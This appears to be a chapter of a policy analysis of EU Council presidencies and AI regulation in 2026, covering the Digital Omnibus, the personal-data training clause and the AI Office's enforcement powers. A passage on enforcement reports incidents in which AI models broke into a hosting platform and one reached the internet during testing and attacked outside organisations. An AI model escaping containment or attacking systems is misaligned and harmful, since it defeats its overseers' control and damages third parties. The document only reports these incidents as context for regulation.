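The Parliament wanted national authorities to be able to act when the AI Office did not. Instead, an authority that suspects a breach can only send the AI Office a reasoned request, and the Office has four months to say whether it will act and, if not, why. The Council therefore kept the Commission's principle of a single supervisor, and national governments kept control over the subjects they care about most. The duties on developers of general-purpose models stayed almost as they were in 2024.

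### Cyprus and the deadline

The AI part of the Omnibus took just over seven months from proposal to final approval, compared with 37 for the AI Act, mostly because of the 2 August 2026 deadline that the Act's negotiators had set in 2023. If no amendment was in force by then, companies would have had to meet the Annex III rules without standards. On 25 February the ambassadors told Cyprus that they wanted a quick agreement, and they would have said the same to any country holding the presidency that spring.

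The deadline also affected the content. The institutions could have postponed the dates in a separate short law, as they had for sustainability duties in 2025, and then negotiated over machinery without a deadline. Because everything was in one proposal, whoever cared most about the other parts could hold up the delay that everybody wanted. This probably helped the Parliament. On 22 April the Council was almost unanimous against moving any product law, but fifteen days later it agreed to move one.

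Few of the changes to the content can be traced to Cyprus. Other governments had asked in writing for the fixed dates, the registration duty and the tighter data rule, and the Parliament wanted them too. The ban came from France, Spain and their allies, and Cyprus was slow to include it. Germany and the Parliament wanted the machinery transfer. Cyprus had no obvious interest in any of these questions, so a national preference is hard to detect in the text and may well not have existed.

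Cyprus's influence on the timetable is much clearer. It had a plan ready before its term, produced three drafts in about five weeks, and reached its mandate and its deal within the months it had aimed for. It dealt with the AI part first and put a draft mandate on the data part to the ambassadors only on 26 June, four days before its term ended. At the telecommunications ministers' meeting on 9 June, two other large files, on telecoms networks and cybersecurity, had only reached the progress report stage. This is what Häge's idea of scheduling power would predict, though in this case everyone already wanted what the chair was pushing for.

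The lists of options were probably Cyprus's most useful work, even if delegations or the Council's permanent staff first suggested what went in them. The first list, three weeks before the deal, included the transfer of the machinery law, which nearly every government then opposed. Keeping it on the list gave the ambassadors a limited concession to fall back on when the talks failed. A German presidency would have found it harder to present the same option as a neutral compromise, which lends some support to Kočí and Antal's view that governments more readily accept small states as brokers.

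A slower presidency might have missed the August deadline. If the May trilogue had failed as well, Ireland would have taken over the dispute on 1 July, with a month left to finish the talks, hold the votes and publish the law. Even on Cyprus's timetable, the amendments were in force only by 29 July, four days before the old deadline, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

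## July to December 2026: Ireland and the dispute over its neutrality

When Ireland took over the presidency on 1 July 2026, the AI part of the Digital Omnibus had been agreed but the data part had not. The data part would amend the GDPR, the cookie rules, and the rules on sharing data and reporting cyber incidents. In March, national leaders had asked for agreement on every pending omnibus by the end of the year, so the deadline fell at the end of Ireland's term.

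The government promised in its 68-page programme to pursue simplification "intensively", Carolan (2026) reported in *Ireland Targets AI Omnibus, Child Safety in EU Presidency Agenda*. It also sought an EU decision on a "digital age of majority", the age at which children could use services such as social media on their own. According to CENTR's *EU policy update June 2026* (2026), a bulletin from the association of Europe's national domain registries, Ireland aimed for a deal with the Parliament on the Digital Omnibus by December. Critics objected to Ireland being in charge of this agenda, most of which would have appeared in any country's programme that year.

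### The case for stepping aside

In July more than 50 academics published an open letter in the Financial Times asking Ireland to withdraw from digital and tax files during its presidency. Scott (2026), in *Blaming Ireland Misses Where Europe’s Digital Agenda is Really Set*, quotes their claim that Ireland's reliance on giant non-EU companies creates "insurmountable conflicts of interest".

Two companies paid almost 40% of Ireland's corporate tax in 2024, or about €11 billion, according to the Irish Fiscal Advisory Council, the state's budget watchdog, cited in The Brussels Times' *Leaked AI proposal, open letter, Google drinks* (2026). The council did not name them, but they are understood to be Apple and Microsoft. Sixteen of the world's 20 largest technology companies operate in Ireland, and the sector employs more than 100,000 people there. Carolan (2026), in *At Ireland’s AI Summit,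 Tech Industry Dominates as Civil Society Sits Out*, adds that some of the tax schemes that attract these companies expire by 2030, so the government has particular reason to keep them happy now.

The academics' second reason was Ireland's record on enforcing the GDPR, which had already shaped the argument over who should enforce the Digital Services Act. Critics also point out that Niamh Sweeney, a commissioner at the Irish regulator, is a former senior Meta official. Benedetta Brevini, a professor at KU Leuven who signed the letter, calls the relationship "state capture". She told The Brussels Times that voters can remove a government but not the heads of Google.

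The critics have good reason to ask for withdrawal instead of a promise to act fairly, even without proof of bad faith. Outsiders see so little of a chair's work that they would struggle to tell a slanted text from an honest compromise.

Ireland could also have withdrawn from chairing some working parties by asking Lithuania or Greece, the other members of its trio, to take its place. Malta had let its trio partners chair some working parties in 2017. Withdrawing would have mattered less on tax, because EU tax laws need unanimity and Ireland can veto them whoever is in the chair.

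### The case for Ireland

Scott argues that critics of the EU's turn from writing digital rules to promoting AI are wrong to blame Ireland, and that the debate "belongs in Brussels, and not Dublin". The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus seven months before Ireland's term, and Ireland's priorities closely follow those of the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen.

Scott also points out that nobody made a similar call for France to step aside when it chaired talks on farm policy in 2022, although it is the EU's largest farm producer and receives the most farm money. By mid-2026, the Irish regulator had imposed more than €4 billion in GDPR fines, far more than any other authority. Its supporters still blame the delays in enforcement on court challenges.

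Barry Colfer, research director at the Institute of International and European Affairs, a Dublin think tank, told The Brussels Times that Ireland is holding its eighth presidency and takes the broker's role "really seriously". He thinks Ireland's views on digital rules simply reflect an EU-wide division. António Costa, the president of the European Council, also called Ireland an honest broker, though he did so while visiting Dublin.

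The point about the agenda is hard to dispute, but it addresses only which files Ireland pursues, and the critics are at least as worried about the wording. The comparison with France is weaker, because the EU had adopted its main farm reform in December 2021, just before France took the chair, and a lack of complaints does not show that France was neutral. The total of Irish fines partly reflects where the companies have their headquarters.

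Michael McNamara, an Irish MEP who helped negotiate the AI part of the omnibus, takes a position between the two. In *Ireland's digital moment*, McNamara (2026) describes Ireland's closeness to the industry as an asset, because the country knows how the rules work in practice, and as an obligation to show that it serves the common interest.

The clause on training AI with personal data allows a closer check of Ireland's neutrality than these general arguments do, because drafts exist from before and after Ireland took over the presidency.

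### From an article to a recital

AI developers were already training models on personal data without consent by relying on "legitimate interest", the GDPR ground that Croatia had tried to add to the ePrivacy Regulation in 2020. The Commission proposed to write this practice into the GDPR as a new Article 88c. Roccia reports that the EU's data protection bodies, in a joint opinion of February 2026, agreed with the reasoning but thought the clause unnecessary.

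A working paper that the Council of the EU circulated under the Cypriot presidency sets out the main conditions in Article 88c. Developers would have to limit the data they collect and tell people more about how they use it, and anyone could object without giving a reason. The article would also keep the GDPR's balancing test between a company's interest and people's rights, with special weight for children.

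Governments first tried to remove the article on AI. Latvia objected that the GDPR does not single out technologies and that a clause for AI would break this principle, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026). Cyprus opposed the article in its second draft, dated 15 April. The idea returned within five weeks, despite Agence Europe's headline *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*.

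On 21 May Cyprus proposed a new recital, 33a, in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026). The recital, which could not create a rule by itself, stated that developing and deploying AI "may be regarded as carried out for a legitimate interest", unless people's rights prevail or another law requires consent. *AI systems may rely on 'legitimate interest,' EU simplification package draft says* (Tar and Newman, 2026) listed it among the draft's main additions.

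A month later Cyprus put a revised version to the ambassadors in the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), dated 22 June. It loosened the wording in three places:

- Companies had to choose "an appropriate" legal basis, where the May text had "the most appropriate".
- Processing "should" be subject to safeguards, where the May text had "shall".
- The example about limiting the data that companies select for training disappeared.

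The recital still protected people whose rights outweigh the company's interest, especially children. So Cyprus, which had no comparable technology industry to protect, had already brought the idea back and then softened one of its safeguards.

Cyprus did not get its mandate. After a meeting on 15 June, several governments complained that the draft did too little to reduce burdens (Newman and Tar, 2026, *EU governments remain divided over plans to simplify digital rules*). Michael McGrath, the commissioner responsible for data protection, blamed member states for weakening the proposal (Agence Europe, *Michael McGrath criticises EU27’s lack of ambition on simplification*). McGrath is a former Irish finance minister, so Ireland could also have influenced this file through the Commission, much as France could have with the Digital Services Act.

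The item then came off the ambassadors' agenda. AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), an update from a Czech industry association, lists Germany, Czechia, Italy, Poland, Sweden, Denmark, Portugal and Austria as the governments that asked for more time. Together they have about 50.4% of the EU's population, far more than the 35% needed for a blocking minority. Ireland, taking over the presidency in July, would have to make concessions to at least some of them.

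### The Irish draft

In September 2026, industry associations asked the Council to restore Article 88c. They argued in the *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026) that a recital would not give companies certainty and that national authorities might interpret it differently.

On 21 September noyb, the Austrian privacy group founded by Max Schrems, published a leaked Irish draft that restored it as Article 88bis. Schrems called the plan a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. According to noyb's *AI* (2026), companies could use almost any personal data they held "in the context of AI", including old social media posts and data about people who had never used an AI service.

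The Irish draft also left out conditions that the Commission had included. ETUCE's *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), a statement by Europe's teachers' unions, lists them as the exclusion for children, data minimisation, transparency and the right to object. This is the critics' best evidence, because Ireland could have revived the Commission's article unchanged but chose a version with fewer protections.

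noyb goes too far, however, when it concludes that such processing would be lawful automatically. ETUCE, which also opposes the clause, acknowledges that the GDPR's general balancing test would still apply, along with the protection for children inside it. Its own fear is more plausible. Once the law names AI as a legitimate interest, regulators and courts may start from the assumption that the interest is a weighty one, and a person objecting would have more to overcome.

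Several governments shared some of these concerns. Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that Spain wanted companies to justify any use of real data and to anonymise it, while Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia defended the GDPR's technological neutrality. In a new draft of 2 October, Ireland added the right to object in Article 21 of the GDPR, as some governments had asked.

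The right to object under Article 21 of the GDPR is weaker than the one the Commission had proposed in Article 88c. Under Article 21, a person has to object on grounds related to their own situation, and the company can refuse if it shows compelling reasons. Someone who wants their old forum posts kept out of a training set would have to explain why their situation justifies it, while Article 88c would have let them object without giving a reason.

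The ambassadors approved the mandate on 21 October. The final clause refers to Article 21 and Article 24, which requires companies to take suitable technical and organisational measures. noyb (2026) points out that both duties would apply even without the reference. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) confirms that the ordinary legitimate-interest rule remains the legal basis.

| Version | Form of the AI clause | Safeguards attached to it |
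|---|---|---|
| Commission, November 2025 | Article 88c | Balancing test, with special weight for children; data minimisation; more transparency; unconditional right to object |
| Cyprus, 15 April 2026 | Article rejected | None needed |
| Cyprus, 21 May | Recital 33a | Balancing test, with special weight for children; data minimisation |
| Cyprus, 22 June | Recital 33a | Balancing test, with special weight for children; general safeguards |
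| Ireland, September | Article 88bis | General GDPR rules, without the Commission's list |
| Ireland, 2 October | Article 88bis | Ordinary right to object added |
| Council mandate, 21 October | Article 88bis | References to the ordinary right to object and to companies' existing duties |

The rest of the mandate was mixed for technology companies. The Commission had wanted to narrow the definition of personal data so that the GDPR would no longer cover some information for companies that could not identify the people concerned. Governments had opposed this since February, and the mandate keeps the existing definition, according to White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The mandate also adds rules on pseudonymisation, which replaces names and similar details with codes.

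The Council also refused to make websites respect a single cookie choice that users set in their browser. Germany and France had opposed that idea as a risk to European business. The mandate lengthens the list of cookies that need no consent, such as those that measure audiences.

### Who voted against, and why it passed

Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the mandate, Rudl reports. Their combined share of the EU's population is:

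18.47 + 2.03 + 0.30 = 20.8%

If the other 24 countries all supported the text, its supporters represented 79.2% of the EU's population. The three could not have blocked it alone, because a blocking minority needs at least four countries. Adding France would have brought their share to almost 36%, enough to block the text, but adding Italy instead would have brought it to only 34%, just short of the threshold.

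Germany's vote had little to do with the AI clause. noyb, The Brussels Times and others report that Germany and other large states informally backed the clause. According to Rudl, Germany wanted the Commission to assess the effects of the cookie changes first. It also thought websites should have to wait three months, rather than the proposed four, before asking again after a user had accepted or refused cookies.

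Germany had also wanted the Council to go further. At the end of September it halted a vote on the omnibus and proposed exempting certain companies, charities and individuals from the GDPR altogether, Ströbele Romero writes, citing Politico. Even some of Germany's usual allies did not support the proposal. Ireland went ahead without it, and the mandate's data protection rules match the compromise under discussion in early October. If Ireland had wanted to loosen the GDPR as far as possible, it would have had the support of Germany, the largest member state.

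Estonia, by contrast, had objected to the clause itself. It was the only one of the clause's four known opponents to vote no; the others were Spain, Bulgaria and Latvia. Together the four have about 13% of the EU's population. Poland, Czechia, Sweden and Denmark had pressed for more changes to the GDPR. If they had joined the three governments that voted no, the group would have represented 35.2% of the population, just enough to block the law. Governments that wanted a looser law were therefore a greater threat to the chair's majority than those that wanted a stricter one.

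### How much of the clause was Irish

The text changed when the chair changed, and the change suited companies on which Ireland depends, which supports the critics. It is harder to show that Ireland wanted the clause more than other governments did. Ireland was not among the 14 governments whose comments appear in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital rules)* (2026), a collection from after the 15 June meeting, but an incoming chair has good reason to stay quiet.

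The clause also seems to have had a majority without Ireland's help. In September, noyb itself wrote that "a likely majority" of member states supported it. Kleine's objection applies to Ireland as it did to earlier chairs. Ireland probably made the clause easier to adopt, but another chair looking for votes after the failure in June would have faced the same pressure to bring it back.

The academics' warning holds up best on the missing safeguards. Ireland's draft clause left out the Commission's conditions, and the other governments had to bargain from there. Those that cared about the right to object spent their effort recovering part of it, and the ordinary right to object looked like a concession. Germany may have asked for the thinner version, since noyb published German comments alongside the Irish draft and described them as a proposal for "massive liberalization". But the chair chooses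 what to put in a compromise text, and Ireland's moved away from the Commission's protections when several governments wanted more of them.

The Irish presidency told The Brussels Times that the package would cut burdens "while fully upholding data privacy". Its spokesperson declined to comment on whether Ireland was acting as an honest broker.

Opinion inside Ireland was also divided. Kitson (2026), in *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy*, reports that 64% of 114 senior compliance professionals surveyed in Irish financial services opposed letting organisations use personal data for AI without consent. The sample is small and comes from one industry, but the respondents would have to apply the rule.

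### The AI summit in Dublin

Ireland scheduled its International AI Summit for 14 October, a week before the ambassadors approved the mandate. Attendance was by invitation. The organisers expected about 1,500 people and did not publish the guest list. The Commission's executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, was due to open the summit with the Irish prime minister, Micheál Martin.

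Carolan counted 45 speaking slots on the official agenda, 37 of them for companies or business groups. The other eight went to three commissioners, Martin, three Irish ministers and one trade unionist. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had prominent places, and Meta, Nvidia, Amazon, Anthropic and the European companies SAP and Mistral were on panels. The agenda listed no academics or civil society groups. After Irish unions complained in July, the organisers added the trade unionist in a ten-minute slot shared with an employers' group. A communications workers' union organised a two-day counter-summit with groups such as Oxfam and the freedom of expression group ARTICLE 19.

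The summit could not have put the AI clause into the Council's text, because the clause was in the Irish draft by September and Ireland had added the right to object twelve days before the event. Conferences also have no formal role in EU law-making. But the summit shows whom the government chose to put on stage while it was chairing the talks, and a more balanced list of speakers would have had little downside. Google also hosted a reception in Brussels to mark the presidency, with protesters across the street, which did not help Ireland's claim to neutrality.

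### The file in December

Ireland has a mandate but cannot start trilogues until the Parliament agrees its position. The Parliament's two lead members on the data part are working through more than 1,500 amendments and expect a position in February 2027. Ireland will therefore miss its target of a deal by the end of the year, and Lithuania will lead the talks for the Council.

The two members disagree about the purpose of the law. Marina Kaljurand, an Estonian social democrat, says there can be "no compromises" on data protection. Aura Salla, a Finnish conservative who ran Meta's EU affairs before her election, wants "a real deregulation agenda" and believes Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it lets them use data. The Parliament may therefore restore the Commission's safeguards, accept the Council's clause or delete it.

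The timetable removes one of the critics' larger worries. A chair has more discretion in trilogues than in the working party, but Ireland will not chair the trilogues on the AI clause.

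## Small states and the supervision of the most capable models

Governments negotiated the rules for general-purpose models but do not enforce them. Article 88 of the AI Act, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, gives the Commission "exclusive powers" over the chapter containing these rules and requires it to entrust the work to its AI Office. The Council presidency has no part in individual cases and cannot open or stop an investigation into a developer.

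The GDPR gave more power to small states that hosted large platforms, above all Ireland. Under the model rules, it makes no difference which member state a developer has its office in. National authorities can ask the Commission to use its powers only when their own work requires it, for example when they are checking a recruitment tool and need to know more about the underlying model.

### What the AI Office can do

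The Commission's enforcement powers over model developers began on 2 August 2026. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three, which the AI Office can use in sequence:

- **Information.** The Office can demand technical documentation and other records from a developer.
- **Evaluation.** If the records are not enough, or if the scientific panel (independent experts who advise the Office) warns of a systemic risk, the Office can test the model or appoint experts to do so. It can ask for access to the source code.
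- **Measures.** It can require a developer to comply with the law or reduce a risk and, in the extreme case, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

A developer can offer commitments, and the Commission can make them binding and close the matter, as it does in competition cases. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as the first tool of choice, with formal powers for cases where talking is not sufficient.

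Independent experts, not governments, drafted the main guide to compliance, the code of practice for general-purpose models. The Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, confirmed in August 2025 that the code was adequate. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories; Meta did not sign.

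The first test of the new powers concerns two American companies. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic said that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The Commission sent both companies requests for information in October. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. The Commission's spokesperson would confirm only that it was assessing the replies.

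The AI Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during tests, so the companies may argue that the law does not apply. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised this problem in October. The Commission will decide the question first, and the EU's courts may make the final ruling. Ireland held the Council presidency throughout, but this gave it no more formal say in the matter than Malta had.

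Governments do have some influence over how much supervision there is. The AI Office had 145 staff in July, including 34 on its regulation and compliance team and 38 on its AI safety team, Soares reports. The Commission asked for another 38 posts in the 2027 budget, which the Council and the Parliament adopt together. Christoph cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people for supervising models alone by 2030. A presidency could press for more posts, although they make up a very small part of the EU's budget.

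### The AI Board

Governments follow the AI Office's work mainly through the AI Board, where every member state has one representative and one vote. The Board aims for consensus, but its first rules of procedure (European Artificial Intelligence Board, 2024) let a simple majority decide if a member asks for a vote. The 14 smallest states, with about 12% of the EU's population, could then outvote the other 13. In the Council, they could block a law but not pass one.

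Small states that win a vote on the Board would still secure only an opinion. The Board advises the Commission and helps national authorities apply the law consistently. According to the list of its tasks on artificialintelligenceact.eu, it can give the Commission its view on the scientific panel's alerts about general-purpose models. Article 90 of the AI Act requires the AI Office to inform the Board before acting on such an alert, and to tell it about measures against developers, but the Board cannot veto the AI Office's actions.

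The chair of the Board also has less power than the chair of a Council working party. A Council presidency controls both the timetable and the compromise text. On the Board, the AI Office drafts the agenda in consultation with the chair, sends out the documents, writes the minutes and chairs the sub-groups. The chair can make the Office call a meeting, but three member states acting together can also ask for an agenda item. Even the scheduling power that Häge found in the Council is much weaker here.

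### Five presidencies in the chair

From the end of 2024, the chair of the Board rotated with the Council presidency. The first rules named Hungary, Poland and Denmark as chairs, in that order, until the end of 2025. Cyprus and Ireland followed in 2026. The Board met ten times between September 2024 and November 2026. The table lists one meeting for each presidency.

| Meeting | Chair | Main subjects |
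|---|---|---|
| 10 December 2024 | Hungary | The Commission's AI plans; progress on the code of practice for models; guidelines on banned practices |
| 24 March 2025 | Poland | How each country organises supervision; third draft of the code; briefing on AI safety; review of the Board's own rules |
| 24 October 2025 | Denmark | Preparations for the Digital Omnibus; first months of the model rules; a code on AI-generated content |
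| 20 March 2026 | Cyprus | National AI strategies; draft code on AI-generated content; progress of the omnibus talks; schemes for testing AI |
| 18 November 2026 | Ireland | AI in industry; recent capabilities and incidents; automation of AI research; new rules for the Board |

Most of these subjects came from the Commission's own programme. In the Commission's *AI Board meeting* (2025), the minutes of the March 2025 session, the Polish chair mainly introduces each item and gives the floor to officials. The meetings under Hungary and Denmark look similar in accounts by the Commission and by ERTICO, a European partnership on transport technology.

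At the March 2025 meeting, several governments asked for more consultation and longer deadlines while the AI Office was preparing the code and its guidelines. The Office arranged a briefing on the third draft of the code ten days later. Member states could discuss the text there, but the experts continued to write it.

Cyprus made the most visible use of chairing both the Council and the AI Board. It told the Board about the omnibus negotiations a week after the ambassadors had approved its mandate, according to the European Commission's *Seventh AI Board meeting* (2026). Under Ireland, the Board discussed AI incidents while the Commission was considering what to do about OpenAI and Anthropic. Ireland probably did not choose that subject, since the Commission drafts the Board's agenda.

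### From rotation to election

The push to change the Board's leadership began in March 2025, when one member proposed a sub-group to review the rules of procedure and the others agreed. That October, Austria proposed a much larger reform. According to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission's influence in AI regulatory body facing challenge*, Austria wanted an elected chair and new procedures that could significantly reduce the Commission's influence over the Board.

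For a few weeks the change looked close. *EU AI regulators' body set for staged reform* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Board could elect its first chair as early as December, once governments had agreed on the length of the term and how often a chair could serve. They did not agree in time, and in late November *EU's AI regulatory body set to retain rotating leadership model until mid-2026* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the plan had stalled. Cyprus took the chair in January, as it would have under the old system.

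On 18 November 2026, with Ireland presiding, the AI Board endorsed new rules under which members elect a chair for two years, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026). The next meeting, expected in early March 2027, will follow these rules. Lithuania will therefore not automatically become chair when it takes over the Council presidency in January.

Under rotation, each of the 27 countries could expect to chair for half a year, or about two or three meetings, every thirteen and a half years. The new system will have only about seven two-year terms in the same period, so most countries will not get a turn. But a small state that wins the election will have four times as long to learn the subject and follow up on what it starts, and because every country has an equal vote, it has a fair chance of winning.

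Austria has a better claim to have shaped this reform than any of the five chairs. It asked for an elected chair while it was an ordinary member, and thirteen months later the Board adopted the change, which required a two-thirds majority, or 18 countries. Other members had backed a review before Austria made its proposal, so Austria may have proposed what many of them already wanted. Its other aim is harder to achieve because the AI Act makes the AI Office the Board's secretariat, and new rules of procedure cannot change that.

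### Votes, coalitions and expertise

A small state still has a vote in the Council whenever the EU amends the AI Act. In 2026 the governments amended the high-risk rules but left the duties of model developers almost unchanged.

Small states can also work together outside the formal institutions. Ministers from the D9+, an informal group of digitally advanced member states, meet to compare positions. They met in Luxembourg in June 2026, shortly before Ireland's presidency. *Ireland’s AI and Digital Minister Niamh Smyth leads Irish delegation*, a press release from Ireland's Department of Enterprise, lists digital sovereignty, simplification and online safety as subjects, and ministers put competitiveness first. None of this is specifically about supervising frontier models, and the group has no formal role in EU law-making.

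Expertise may be a better route for small states, because the Commission is short of it. In its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026), the Commission noted that most leading organisations that test models before release are outside the EU. It plans to set criteria for outside testers and to fund an EU evaluation centre or network in 2027, drawing on what member states already know. A small country with a good team of evaluators could matter more to the AI Office than a large country without one.

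The experts would have that kind of influence more than their governments would. For example, the scientific panel's chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, is Irish, but the panel's members are independent and do not represent their countries.

### The dispute over access to Mythos

In May 2026, European finance ministers demanded access to Anthropic's Mythos, a model that could find unknown flaws in computer systems. Anthropic was limiting who could use it, and European banks and firms did not have access. Officials complained that they were judging the danger from rumours, according to *Euro finance chiefs want Mythos access to prepare defences*, a Bloomberg report published by The Star. The White House opposed giving the model to more companies, so European access depended partly on American policy.

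Spain's economy minister, Carlos Cuerpo, led the demand at a meeting of the Eurogroup, the euro area's finance ministers. He wanted Europe to consider using laws such as the AI Act to help guarantee access. The AI Office can demand access to a model for its own evaluation and can order a company to restrict or withdraw it, but none of its enforcement powers lets it make a company offer the model to a bank.

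Kyriakos Pierrakakis, the Eurogroup's president, said that ministers would have to return to the subject and that Europe needed channels of communication with the United States. He is Greece's finance minister, so a minister from a smaller state did have a prominent role in the discussion. But the Eurogroup elects its president for two and a half years, and Cyprus, which held the rotating Council presidency at the time, did not chair it.

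The Commission then took over. Valdis Dombrovskis, the economy commissioner, said that Anthropic had briefed the Commission on the model's abilities and risks, and that he wanted European companies to be able to test their defences, according to The Star's *EU in talks with Anthropic to get banks tested for Mythos flaws*. In June Anthropic offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Pisonero Hernández reported in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* that the two sides still had to agree on how ENISA would keep the model secure.

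The Commission's action plan followed on 7 July. In it, the Commission complained that "non-transparent, foreign-led processes" often determine who can use such models, and promised a "blueprint" by the end of the year with criteria for giving European organisations access. The blueprint should also cover what the EU would do if a company or a foreign government cut off access, but it will put no new obligations on developers. The Commission will also consider buying access jointly with member states.

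Even Spain, with almost 11% of the EU's population, had to rely on the Commission to negotiate. The offer to ENISA came after the ministers complained, but the Commission was already in contact with Anthropic when the ministers met, so their pressure may have done little more than speed up the offer.

### The leaders' meeting in Dublin

Ireland hosted an informal meeting of EU leaders on 13 November 2026. Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026) describes it as their first in-depth discussion of AI. The written conclusions of Estonia's 2017 summit had mentioned AI twice. Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who has warned about its dangers, joined the leaders in 2026, according to Euronews' *EU leaders discuss how to boost Europe's AI industry* (2026).

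The Irish prime minister, Micheál Martin, hosted the meeting, but António Costa, the president of the European Council, chaired it. Its outcomes mostly concerned money and industry. Costa called for faster adoption of AI and more investment. Von der Leyen spoke of seven "gigafactories", very large computing centres, for which she expected to raise about €30 billion. She estimated that Europe's wider ambitions for technological sovereignty would need at least €500 billion. Macron announced that he and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, would host a meeting of European technology leaders in Paris in December.

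Supervision got less attention, though Costa stressed the importance of supervision and international cooperation. He said the leaders would return to AI governance in February 2027. Lithuania will hold the Council presidency by then, but Costa will still draft the leaders' agenda.

Hosting probably helped Ireland draw attention to AI. Ireland had also organised a European AI Innovation Month with the Commission. According to Ireland's Department of Enterprise, it began with the Dublin summit on 14 October and ended in Belgium on 17 November. The leaders met during those weeks, but the next steps fell to the Commission, the European Council's president, and France with the Netherlands. The meetings in Dublin produced no decision about how the EU supervises frontier models.

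### How far small states can steer

The case for small states rests on what they did while laws were still under negotiation. A presidency drafts compromise texts, sets the schedule and brokers deals. Small states' clearest successes in the role were in scheduling, such as Belgium's early vote on the AI Act and Cyprus's quick deal on the 2026 amendments.

The evidence that small states controlled the content of the rules on AI models while holding the presidency is much weaker, because later negotiators replaced most of what Slovenia and Czechia had written about general-purpose AI.

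Critics of this view can point to the large states. France, Germany and Italy weakened the model rules in late 2023, which no three small states could have done. But their size gave them strong influence in the Council and much less over the Parliament, which refused to settle for the codes of conduct they wanted.

The Commission's monopoly on enforcement is the strongest reason to doubt that small states have influence once the law is in force, and the October requests to OpenAI and Anthropic support that doubt. But the monopoly limits large states too, since Germany has no more right than Estonia to tell the AI Office whom to investigate. A small state may even prefer this, because under national enforcement the power would have gone to whichever country hosted the companies.

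Small states might also be glad not to face Washington alone. Soares reports that after the Commission fined Google €890 million in July under the Digital Markets Act, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". Ireland's record complicates this argument, because its regulator has already imposed large GDPR fines on American firms.

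American developers dominate the field, which limits what any European government can achieve, whatever its size, as Spain found over Mythos. Soares names six signatories of the code, and only Mistral is European. France has somewhat more room than the others because it has a leading developer, but that also gives it a reason to want lighter rules. A small state without such a company can argue for strict supervision with little harm to its own industry. Ireland is an exception because it has no frontier developer but relies heavily on tax from American technology companies.

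## How quickly the rules can change under a rotating chair

The EU took just over three years to pass the AI Act and seven months to amend it. The Council presidency rotated during both processes, so rotation alone cannot explain the difference. The table compares the six main digital files in completed months, up to 5 December 2026. The last column includes the presidency in office on the day of the Commission's proposal.

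| File | Proposed | Outcome | Months to the Council's position | Months to the outcome | Presidencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ePrivacy Regulation | 10 January 2017 | Commission approved withdrawal, 16 July 2025 | 49 | 102 | 18 |
| Digital Services Act | 15 December 2020 | Adopted 4 October 2022 | 11 | 21 | 5 |
| AI Act | 21 April 2021 | Adopted 21 May 2024 | 19 | 37 | 7 |
| Child sexual abuse regulation | 11 May 2022 | Still under negotiation | 42 | 54 so far | 10 so far |
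| Digital Omnibus, AI part | 19 November 2025 | Adopted 29 June 2026 | 3 | 7 | 2 |
| Digital Omnibus, data part | 19 November 2025 | Still under negotiation | 11 | 12 so far | 3 so far |

The number of presidencies is a poor measure of the harm rotation does, because files that governments disagree on stay in the Council longer and so pass through more presidencies. Some of the delay happens outside the Council. Almost half of the AI Act's 37 months came after the governments had agreed on their position, and for six of those months they were waiting for the Parliament.

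### What the fast files had in common

The two halves of the Digital Omnibus make the best comparison because the Commission proposed them on the same day and the same governments chaired the talks on both. The Council agreed its position on the AI part in under four months but took eleven months on the data part. The AI part had a legal deadline because the high-risk rules would otherwise have applied from 2 August 2026. The data part had only a target set by national leaders, and Ireland will miss it.

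The deadline affected even the last steps. The ambassadors cleared the AI text on 24 June. The Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026) records that employment and health ministers adopted it five days later, which they could do because any group of ministers can approve an agreed text. It entered into force on 27 July, the third day after publication. EU laws normally enter into force on the twentieth day, which would have been 13 August, eleven days after the deadline.

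A deadline helps negotiators agree only if they all dislike what happens when it passes. The temporary law on scanning for child abuse images also had an expiry date, in April 2026, and it lapsed because many members of the Parliament preferred no law to the one on offer.

A narrow scope also helps rules change quickly. In March 2024, after farmers' protests in many countries, the Commission proposed loosening some farm rules, and the Council adopted the change less than two months later, on 13 May. The 2025 directive that postponed sustainability duties was adopted even faster. The data part of the omnibus, by contrast, reopened the GDPR, the cookie rules and several other laws at once.

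The Digital Services Act passed in 21 months even though it had no legal deadline and a broad scope. France wanted it, and no group of large states opposed its main ideas. France and Germany also asked for a delay to the AI Act the day before the Commission proposed one. Among the slow files, France and Italy helped to defeat Finland's ePrivacy text, and Germany was part of the minority that held up detection orders. Six files are too few to separate these causes, but agreement among the large states probably matters most.

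### Changing laws without a full impact assessment

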